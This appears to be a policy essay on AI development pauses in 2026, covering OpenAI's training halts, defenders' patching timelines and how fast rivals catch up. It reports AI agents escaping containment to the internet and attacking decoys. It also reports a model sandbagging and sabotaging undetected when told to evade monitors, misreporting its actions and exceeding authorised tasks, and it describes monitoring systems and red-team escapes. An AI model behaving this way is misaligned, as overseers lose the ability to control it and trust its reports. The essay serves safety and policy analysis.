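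Monitoring changed more. Before the incident, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and left some training and testing with tools unmonitored. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. Since 7 August it has also covered every other use of Astra with tools. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding a concern. If the alert is among the most serious, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

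These protections are expensive. The extra computing power for monitoring, about 20%, is needed long after the pause. OpenAI says the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure for either. Experts who spoke to Fortune estimated that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes staff time and any benefit lost because research took longer.

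OpenAI also reported better behaviour from Astra than from Sol. One test gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted decoys in the surrounding systems, to see whether they would attack the decoys instead of doing the work. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack the decoys in 56% of tests according to the company's statement of 1 September, or 48% according to the launch announcement, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

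The pause should not be credited with all of this improvement. The comparison is between two different models, rather than Astra before and after the pause. OpenAI attributes the improvement to several long-running projects, some of which changed pretraining and so must have come before the two-week pause in July and August. The company did strengthen alignment training, which aims to make a model act as its developers intend, but its published results cannot show how much difference that made.

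Other results were less reassuring. Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. On 9 September, OpenAI revised its system card to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. This finding is especially important because OpenAI's decoy test had suggested that the same broad weakness was gone.

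### The September halt

On 20 September, a configuration error let an OpenAI research model gain limited internet access during training. This was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since announcing its new protections, and it came 23 days after the company restarted its largest run. Kahn concludes that the August improvements were insufficient. At the least, OpenAI had resumed training with a gap that its checks had missed.

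OpenAI had improved its ability to notice an escape more than its ability to stop one. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but according to Mint, the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. That is much longer than the 30 minutes the August procedure gives staff to dismiss a serious alert or pause the activity.

This halt was broader than the summer pause. OpenAI stopped training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models, whereas in August it had kept much of that work going under new controls. It said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and then doing more red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses.

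The red-teaming justified some of the delay, because it exposed weaknesses that would have remained if OpenAI had only corrected the original error and restarted. Teams of agents testing the company's defences found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape and reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the halt began.

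On 23 October OpenAI published its own account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes moving training and evaluation into offline environments. By November the company considered training without live internet access the responsible approach for frontier models. This change goes further than fixing individual flaws because it removes the internet access that agents had repeatedly misused.

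Outsiders have had only limited opportunities to check OpenAI's security. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they reported their findings on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

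OpenAI may also have missed some incidents. The research firm Transluce reported evidence that one of OpenAI's agents may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered Kahn's questions about this when his article appeared. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. The count grew partly because the search became more thorough, so the increase does not show that the agents were becoming more dangerous.

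### A withheld model and a postponed training run

In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A different model had reached the internet on 20 September.

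OpenAI wanted to train a model that would persist with hard tasks, but a more persistent model may also continue when it should stop and ask for permission. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when work becomes difficult. OpenAI therefore withheld the model because of how it behaved, not because of a newly discovered ability to cause harm. OpenAI still had the model, since it had only held back the release.

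In August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a similar pause, Axios reported. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a 30 November essay that also proposed legislation, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company would use the time to improve security and alignment while smaller-scale research continued. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

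The AI Futures Project modelled this delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Such a large difference is plausible because delaying one training run does not stop other sources of progress. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods and use them when the run begins, which recovers some of the lost time. They can also use the spare computing power for other experiments, much as OpenAI's researchers did in August. Rival developers also continue their work, and one of them may reach a dangerous capability first.

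The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, so its precision depends on assumptions about how much each of these sources contributes. Even if the estimate is right and the delay barely postpones dangerous capabilities, six weeks of security work could still protect Anthropic's next model from theft or stop it from escaping during training. But a delay of this kind gives the rest of society only a few more days to prepare.

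### The cases compared

| Case | Trigger | Scope | Length | Condition for resuming | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | Mainly the Hugging Face incident | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | No single test announced; the time went on stronger security and wider monitoring | OpenAI |
| Hold on OpenAI's largest run | The incident and early evidence about Astra | One large reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August; start date unclear | New safety and security requirements in place | OpenAI |
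| Restrictions on Astra | An evaluation that could not rule out Critical capability | Internal Astra work below the new security standard | Different for each workload | Each workload meets the standard | OpenAI |
| September halt | A containment failure | Training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Gap closed and further red-teaming completed | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Public release | Open-ended | Model meets OpenAI's safety standards | OpenAI |
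| Anthropic's delay | No incident | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No test announced; the aim is better security and alignment | Anthropic |

Only the restrictions on Astra followed directly from a dangerous capability evaluation. The broadest halt followed an actual escape, which is easier to act on than a test score because developers don't have to infer that the model could do the same thing in realistic conditions. They also learn of something to repair, which helps them decide when to resume. But the harm may already have happened, as it had at Hugging Face.

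The companies themselves decided when to stop and when they had done enough. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on Astra's release, and the company's leadership made the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the same group may also review decisions during development, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These arrangements partly separate the people who build a model from those who approve it, but both groups belong to the same organisation.

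An outsider cannot tell from this record whether any of the pauses was the right length. Twenty-seven days passed between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its release, but the company would have spent some of that time preparing the launch anyway. Measuring the delay would require the schedule OpenAI had before the warning. Judging whether the delay was long enough would require the full evidence that the safeguards worked. The public has only a summary, which leaves out details of OpenAI's internal safeguards report that the company considered unsuitable for publication, including information that might help attackers.

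Independent reviewers could see such details without making them public. On 28 September, while its training was still halted, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration. If reviewers had this documentation before a restart, they could check the developer's reasons for resuming in time to object.

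## What do defenders gain from extra time?

OpenAI used its 2026 pauses mainly to repair its own systems. But most of the people a dangerous model could harm are outside the company, in hospitals, banks, power companies and the small volunteer teams that maintain widely used software. A delay protects them only if they can fix weaknesses before attackers get a tool that finds them.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this window an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It lasts from when people can clearly foresee that models will soon have a hazardous ability until that ability is widely available. Toner argues that the window must close eventually because costs fall, so a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. To keep the ability from attackers forever, a government would have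 to monitor a growing number of people more and more closely.

Developers can extend the buffer by keeping new models private for a while. They can also start it earlier through better forecasting, which requires no pause. Dangerous capability evaluations help with this, since defenders who learn of a bad result know what to prepare for. That preparation is part of adaptation, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines as reducing the expected harm from a capability once it has spread to a given extent.

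### From a flaw to a repaired machine

A software flaw remains open to attack until people find it, confirm that it is real, and write, distribute and install a patch. AI has sped up some of these steps much more than others.

AI models can now help people find software flaws quickly. *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* (Fernholz) describes how Max Justicz, a robotics executive and security hobbyist, asked GPT-5.6 Sol to search code in which he had once found a bug. Within two hours, the search had turned up a severe flaw affecting servers that run Ubuntu, a popular version of the Linux operating system.

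Confirming a suspected software flaw takes far more human effort than finding one with AI. Anthropic (2026) reports on a public dashboard that by 2 November its Claude models had flagged 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source software, of which outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the flaws they reviewed. Anthropic says this human review limits how quickly it can report what its models find.

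Anthropic also sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, without an outside review, leaving the maintainers to check them. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, looks at 34 reports that Anthropic's scanning service sent to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Curl's maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. These results differ from Anthropic's 94.2% partly because that figure includes genuine bugs that maintainers decline to fix.

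After accepting a report of a serious flaw found by Claude Mythos Preview, maintainers took two weeks on average to write a patch, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). That average can only include flaws that somebody has fixed, so it probably understates the usual wait. Some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

Distributing patches requires some secrecy. By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes its details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that happens within the 90 days. Popular software may need a larger effort. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work on critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. PHP's maintainers led the fixes while security companies prepared protections before the announcement.

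Installation is the hardest step for outsiders to observe. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release a fix, and warns that users may not have installed it widely, so the count doesn't measure how many machines are still vulnerable. The convention's 45 days are meant to give users time to update, so they roughly indicate how long the industry thinks installation takes. With two weeks added for writing the patch, the process takes about two months for a serious flaw, not counting any wait for confirmation. That is more than twice the notice OpenAI gave before releasing Astra.

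Attackers can also find a flaw by comparing the code before and after a patch. Delays in installing patches become more dangerous as models get better at writing exploits.

### What defenders found and fixed in 2026

The best-documented effort is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April. It gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview but kept the model from the public. Partners found at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that more than 9,300 patches had been released by October. That is about 7% of the roughly 135,000 flaws that the partners and Anthropic had found.

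The true share is probably higher. Fewer than half of the 33 organisations surveyed for these figures disclosed how many flaws they had patched (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

The figures for open-source software are more complete. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 629, or about 12%. VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's more detailed public ledger, 15 more than in September, and calls the result a staggering failure. But VulnCheck has also traced 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic, so the ledger is a poor measure of how many flaws maintainers have dealt with. Even by the higher count of 629 fixes, most of the reported flaws were still open.

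In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was withholding details of the flaws it had found and asking people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. It has tried to address the objection by posting a digital fingerprint of each finding. Outsiders can later use the fingerprints to check that Anthropic hasn't altered the details, but they still can't judge how serious the hidden flaws are.

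OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. In November it gave selected members GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI's agents flagged 2,308 possible flaws in Linux's kernel, or core, and reproduced 1,724 of them. They wrote working exploits for 948 distinct flaws that would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The whole search cost about $1.21 million in computing. OpenAI sent the kernel's maintainers 304 critical flaws with proposed patches, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*. Ten days later, the maintainers had fixed 61 flaws and were preparing patches for another 43.

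Flaws get fixed faster when the people who find them also control the code. Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a commercially available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes the speed largely to businesses fixing their own software. Mozilla, which employs engineers to maintain its Firefox browser, soon fixed more than 60 flaws found with GPT-6 Cyber.

AI companies have begun putting more of their effort into repair. TNW (2026) reports that Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, partly to automate patching. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes agents that draft a patch and test whether it blocks the attack, after which engineers review it before adopting it. Early signs suggest that repairs are catching up. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused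 AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, as writing on 8 November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true".

Defenders can also protect against flaws that nobody has found yet by limiting the code that strangers can reach, rather than repairing flaws one at a time. Anthropic reviewed 25 open-source projects for code that was exposed unnecessarily. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* gives the example of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, where anyone could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code for a feature that was switched off. A fix put about 20% of the code out of reach of people who had not logged in.

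The number of attacks this work prevented is much harder to estimate. VulnCheck counts 442 Anthropic-linked flaws and knows of only two that attackers have used. Todd reports a similar rate for AI-discovered flaws in general, 14 out of 1,061 in the first half of 2026, which is roughly the rate for all flaws. Many of the repairs may therefore have prevented no attacks. But these figures come from a period when few attackers had tools as good as the defenders', so they are weak evidence about what would happen to unpatched flaws once attackers have comparable tools.

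### When the dangerous tool is also the defensive one

Stopping a hazardous capability can also stop defenders from using it to find and fix flaws, as Mozilla did with Firefox. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of the browser. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that later in the year GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more that Mozilla rated as high severity. On Linux, GPT-6 Cyber produced working exploits for 948 flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol had produced them for only 166 using the same search software.

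OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, the level that led it to restrict work on Astra in August. If OpenAI had instead ended all work on cyber skills then, Mozilla would not have had GPT-6 Cyber's help in finding those 81 flaws. The flaws might have stayed in Firefox until another developer built a comparable model or an attacker got hold of one.

A release hold that gives defenders early access avoids this problem. To see how it differs from a pause, suppose a developer will finish a model in month 3, attackers will get an equivalent model from rivals by month 9, and attackers could bypass the safeguards on any public release.

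| Developer's choice | Defenders get the model | Attackers get an equivalent | Defenders' head start |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Immediate public release | Month 3 | Month 3 | None |
| Release hold with access for defenders | Month 3 | Month 9 | 6 months |
| Two-month pause, then the same hold, with rivals unaffected | Month 5 | Month 9 | 4 months |
| Two-month pause, then the same hold, with rivals delayed equally | Month 5 | Month 11 | 6 months |

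In this example, the pause never lengthens the head start, and shortens it if rivals carry on. If rivals slow down too, defenders get two more months before attackers are ready, but they work with older tools during those months.

Those months could still be valuable to anyone with a long list of known flaws. Open-source maintainers had thousands of unpatched reports by November 2026. A stronger model would have given them more before they had dealt with the old ones, so they had more use for time, staff and help writing patches. The same two-month pause would help them and hold back Mozilla, which could fix flaws quickly but needed a better model to find the ones it had missed.

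A release hold has drawbacks beyond the risk of theft. The developer has to decide which defenders get access during the hold, and its safeguards can hinder defenders after release. OpenAI warned when it announced Astra's rating that its extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate security work.

### Why biology is different

Some capabilities may help attackers well before anyone can build a defence. IFP, a Washington think tank, calls a field "offense-dominant" if people cannot develop or deploy defences in time to address the risks from new AI capabilities. IFP suggests that parts of biology may fit this description, noting that current models can design working viral genomes. Because the definition depends on timing, a field can stop being offence-dominant once the right defences are in place.

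A vaccine takes much longer to deploy than a software patch, which a company can copy to millions of machines at almost no cost. Scientists have to design and test the vaccine, factories have to make it, and health workers have to give it to people one at a time. The first Covid-19 vaccines set a record for speed, but they still took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, and most of the world waited longer for a dose.

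Other biological defences are slow for different reasons. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, but a customer refused by one company may try another, so screening works well only when most suppliers take part. Disease surveillance needs laboratories, staff and a way to share results, all in place before an outbreak. Toner's list of useful measures also includes stockpiles of protective equipment, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and a universal flu vaccine.

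A pause on biological capabilities would hurt defenders less than a pause on cyber capabilities, because masks and screening rules do not depend on a frontier model. It might still delay vaccines, because better models could speed up the research. But a short pause would also achieve much less than it would in cyber. OpenAI put new barriers around its training systems in two weeks, while a country could barely begin planning a vaccine factory in that time. Developers can add refusals and content filters faster, but these protect people only while the developer controls the model.

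Early warning is therefore especially valuable in biology. Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. Governments could have responded to that warning by starting to stockpile and screen, whether or not any developer paused.

Parts of cybersecurity have the same problem as biology. In tests with the industrial security company Dragos, an OpenAI model found two previously unknown flaws in engineering software on a mock power plant. The software manages data for protective relays, which trip circuit breakers when something goes wrong. An operator may have to schedule a shutdown before changing equipment like this, and some older devices may never receive an update. A power company would probably need more than two months to repair a flaw after it was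 found.

### Time inside the laboratory

An AI developer can carry out every step of a repair on its own systems without waiting for a volunteer to write the patch or for millions of customers to install it. A pause of a few weeks can therefore improve the laboratory's own security more than it improves security elsewhere.

A developer can also use the model it is worried about to test its defences. In controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined several flaws to escape from isolated virtual machines and run code on the computers hosting them. OpenAI then patched software, tightened its network restrictions and reported the problems to the makers of the affected products. This work did not require training a more capable model, so a developer could do it during a pause.

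Alignment is harder to finish on a schedule than network isolation. Engineers can check whether they have cut a cluster off from the internet, but they have no comparable check that a model will behave well in a situation nobody tested. Tests can still show large improvements. In a later decoy test without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left the decoys alone in 99.93% of trials and GPT-5.6 Cyber in 94.49%, as Clubic reports. The failure rate fell from about one trial in 18 to one in 1,400, but OpenAI declined to explain what the model did in the remaining trials.

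If the danger is that a model acts against its developer's wishes, a pause may help mostly by giving the developer more time to work on the model. Toner limits the case for adaptation buffers to misuse by people, and is much less confident that society could adapt to machines more capable than humans. Hospitals and banks can patch their software against a rogue model as they would against a criminal, but they can't correct the model's training.

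The benefit also depends on what researchers do instead of the paused work. IFP proposes that pacing should move computing power and staff from the riskiest automated research to wider use of existing AI, or to work on safety and society's resilience. The computing power that OpenAI's researchers moved from Astra to other models in August helped defenders only if the new work was about safety.

### When a pause gives defenders nothing

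A pause can be too short to clear the backlog of reported flaws. If all 629 open-source patches on Anthropic's dashboard came in the seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers were fixing about 90 flaws a month. At that pace, they would need around four years to clear the other 4,458 reports, and a two-week pause would allow roughly 40 more fixes. Some of those reports are mistaken or trivial, and the pace may be rising, so clearing the backlog could take much less time. Forty fixes could also matter a great deal if maintainers fixed the worst flaws first. Still, more staff and better patching tools would probably help open-source projects more than a few extra weeks.

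Governments may also leave the time unused. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, partly because restrictions on AI companies are easier to justify than changes across society. This is a particular danger in biology, where public bodies do much of the work. A year's pause without money for vaccines or surveillance would leave people about as exposed as before.

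Sometimes attackers already have the capability, or will get it without the leading developer's help. The security company Wiz independently found the PHP flaws that OpenAI was coordinating repairs for, so holding back one company's model would not have kept the flaws hidden. Toner also warns that somebody could discover a technique that suddenly makes widely available models much better at hacking. The buffer would then end early, and pausing work on the next model would not restore it.

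Finally, outsiders can't prepare for a danger they don't know about. OpenAI didn't disclose its two-week summer pause until it had ended, so while it lasted it could help only the company's own defenders. The warning about Astra was more useful to everyone else because it came before the model's release.

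## How soon would others reach the same capability?

Defenders can prepare only until someone else builds, copies or steals the capability that alarmed the developer. Most estimates of this diffusion lag in 2026 fall between three and eight months. That leaves time for a pause of a few weeks, but the lag depends on the capability and the rival, and pausing can change it.

### How a capability spreads

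Rivals can develop a capability independently. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A pause at one company would not have stopped the other from finding them. Independent development depends on a rival's own chips and staff, so one company's pause barely slows it unless the rival pauses too.

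Published methods save rivals from repeating experiments. If a developer halts only its training runs, its researchers can still publish, and staff who leave can still take ideas to their new jobs. A pause slows the spread of methods to rivals only if it also halts experiments, because there are then fewer new methods to learn from.

A rival can distil a stronger model by sending it many questions, collecting the answers and any visible reasoning, and training its own model to imitate them. A pause on training limits rivals to imitating older models. Withholding a release works more directly, since outsiders can't distil a model they can't use. Developers can also make distillation harder without withholding anything. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Western companies now obscure their models' reasoning, and in October Anthropic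 described stronger defences against distillation.

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets its full capability at once. Pausing training leaves existing weights exposed to theft, but it delays creating a more valuable target.

Open release gives the capability to anyone who can run the model, and a pause at one company does not bind another. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* describes how the Chinese company Z.ai handled GLM-5.3, an open-weight model whose cyber skills emerged late in training. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to finish safety tests and strengthen security. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques still got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. But the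 UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no model to sell, also met little resistance from two other Chinese open-weight models, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

### Why the estimates differ

The shortest recent estimate is about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index of AI ability to find the first publicly available closed model that matched each major open-weight one. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

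The lag looks longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models using an index of cyber ability from the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by about four to eight months, but that is a judgement about the two countries, not a comparison of particular models.

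Cyber skills don't always lag further than general ability, though. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2, Z.ai's June 2026 model. It matched a December 2025 model overall and a February 2026 model on cyber, lags of six and four months. Epoch AI finds that cyber lags further than general ability, which has trailed by an average of four months since January 2026.

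How long others take to catch up also depends on the difficulty of the task. On short exercises that test one skill at a time, AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3, reported by eWeek, also vary by task. The model scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at detecting vulnerabilities (84.5% against 83.8%) but far lower at building exploits (54.4% against 78.0%). If a developer's evaluation finds that its model can build exploits, as OpenAI's did with Astra, others may therefore take longer to match it than a general index suggests.

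Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi suspected that an earlier Kimi model did better on benchmarks than in practical use, and guessed that it was six months behind.

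The answer also depends on the date of the comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, although the model hadn't changed. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

All these measurements also describe a level that open-weight models have already reached. When Raschka made the comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, and nobody knew when an open-weight model would match that. Past lags are only a rough guide. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, charted a lag of almost ten months for one DeepSeek model at the end of 2024 and of 2.2 months for a later one. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability today needs to forecast the lag, and should plan for a range of possible lags.

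A pause at the frontier cannot keep some attack capabilities scarce, because models behind the frontier already have them. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a study in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

However, many people who have a model's weights can't run it. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Criminals can rent the hardware or pay a hosting company for access, but that costs money and leaves records. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match the frontier. A lone attacker may therefore wait longer for the same capability than a state or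 a well-funded gang.

### Would a halt surrender the lead?

NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued after Kimi K3 appeared that the US should not slow AI development through excessive regulation. The reasoning behind this view is that a six-month pause would erase a six-month lead.

The AI Futures Project disputes subtracting the full length of a pause from the US lead, because Chinese companies rely heavily on American models and algorithms. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted, although the lead is only four to eight months. These figures imply that Chinese developers would advance at between one-third and two-thirds of the recent American pace, so a six-week halt would shorten the US lead by two to four weeks.

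That discount is probably too generous for a short pause. Rivals could still distil American models already on the market and learn from methods published before the halt, so they would slow down only after using up this material. For a pause of a few weeks, it is safer to assume that the leader loses a day of its lead for every day it stops. Even then, a six-week national halt would leave two and a half to six and a half months of a four-to-eight-month lead. "Surrender" is therefore the wrong word for a halt that short, though it is fair for one of a year or more, even on the AI Futures Project's estimate.

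The estimate also depends on how much Chinese developers rely on distilling US models. thezvi thinks distillation from Claude contributed to Kimi K3's strength but accounts for nowhere near all of it, and that much of it came from the model's size. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. If they are right, a halt would slow them less and the US would lose its lead sooner.

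Some trends suggest that open-weight models might catch up with closed ones even without a pause. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, measured the length of task that models can complete. This length doubled every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, and open-weight models were 4.4 months behind. If both trends continued, open-weight models would draw level in about 11 months. But catching up is easier than leading, so their faster growth may not last as they get closer. Raschka found lags of 71, 130, 95 and 175 days at four major releases since 2024, so the gap has not shrunk steadily.

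Governments can widen the gap too. Tom's Hardware reports that tighter American rules on renting out advanced chips abroad, together with the new defences against distillation, could extend the lag to about nine months. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it has less access to such chips. Huawei's forthcoming alternative has about one twenty-fifth the peak speed of Nvidia's latest chip for running models. IFP recommends stronger chip controls, action against distillation and better protection of weights, partly to give the US more time to manage the risks of automated AI research. A government that expects to need a pause could adopt these measures beforehand.

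The AI Futures Project also replies to Sacks that the US could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. That would work only if American officials recognized the danger and acted early, since a large training run takes time to restart and finish. Published scores don't cover models that Chinese developers keep private, so the officials would need good intelligence, which IFP also wants the government to improve.

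A single company has much less room to pause than a country does. The cryptographic discoveries suggest that, for some capabilities, the gap between leading American companies is close to zero. The National Security Agency asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies replied that slowing legitimate research "will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". That is probably true, but if adversaries learn from American models and methods, a suspension might still delay their discoveries until more organisations had changed their encryption. If adversaries work independently, it would mainly delay warning those organisations about the weaknesses.

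### Cheaper training weakens a limit on large runs

A regulator might stop only the largest training runs, because they are the easiest to identify. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power, so a capability that takes a run over the legal limit this year may later take one under it.

In one recent estimate of this progress, Moonshot says that changes to Kimi K3's architecture made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2, released a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. The figure is self-reported, and it covers only the architecture, so better data and training methods could add to it.

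Suppose a dangerous model would need *k* times the permitted computing power with today's methods, and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year. The limit then keeps the model out of reach for log *k* / log *g* years. The table gives this number of years for Moonshot's rate and for a hypothetical rate twice as high.

| Computing power needed today | Limit lasts, at 2.5 times a year | Limit lasts, at 5 times a year |
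|---|---:|---:|
| 3 times the limit | 14 months | 8 months |
| 10 times the limit | 30 months | 17 months |

By the same arithmetic, a company with a third of the leader's computing power could train a model as capable as the leader's current one after 14 months at the slower rate, or after 8 months at the faster one, even without seeing any of that model's outputs.

The computing power needed for a given capability falls too slowly to matter much during a pause of a few weeks. At Moonshot's rate, it falls by about 10% in six weeks, but by 60% in a year. To keep a limit on computing power equally strict for a year, a regulator would have to lower it by 60%, which would bring many smaller developers under the rule.

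A limit on large training runs can also miss the training that produces dangerous capabilities. GLM-5.3's cyber skills emerged in post-training, which follows pretraining and often uses less computing power. The AI Futures Project would therefore measure capabilities directly and adjust the rules as capabilities rise. Even the full halt it describes would let people find more efficient ways to run models. Companies could also generate training data before the halt and use it afterwards.

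### How much of the window a pause uses

A pause uses up part of the time before others reach the same capability. The table below shows how much, assuming rivals continue at their usual pace.

| Time until others have the capability | Used by a two-week pause | Used by a six-week pause |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 months (best open-weight model, general ability) | 15% | 45% |
| 4 to 8 months (China, general ability) | 6 to 11% | 17 to 34% |
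| 6 to 7 months (best open-weight model, cyber) | 7 to 8% | 20 to 23% |

OpenAI's summer pause lasted about two weeks, a small part of the window for a cyber capability. Anthropic's six-week delay would use over a fifth of that window, or nearly half of the shorter general window. The value of that time depends on the repairs made during it. A serious flaw in open-source software takes about two months to go from an accepted report to an installed patch, which is roughly 30% of the cyber window. If defenders start only after the pause ends, the pause uses up part of the window without advancing any repairs.

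### When the clock starts

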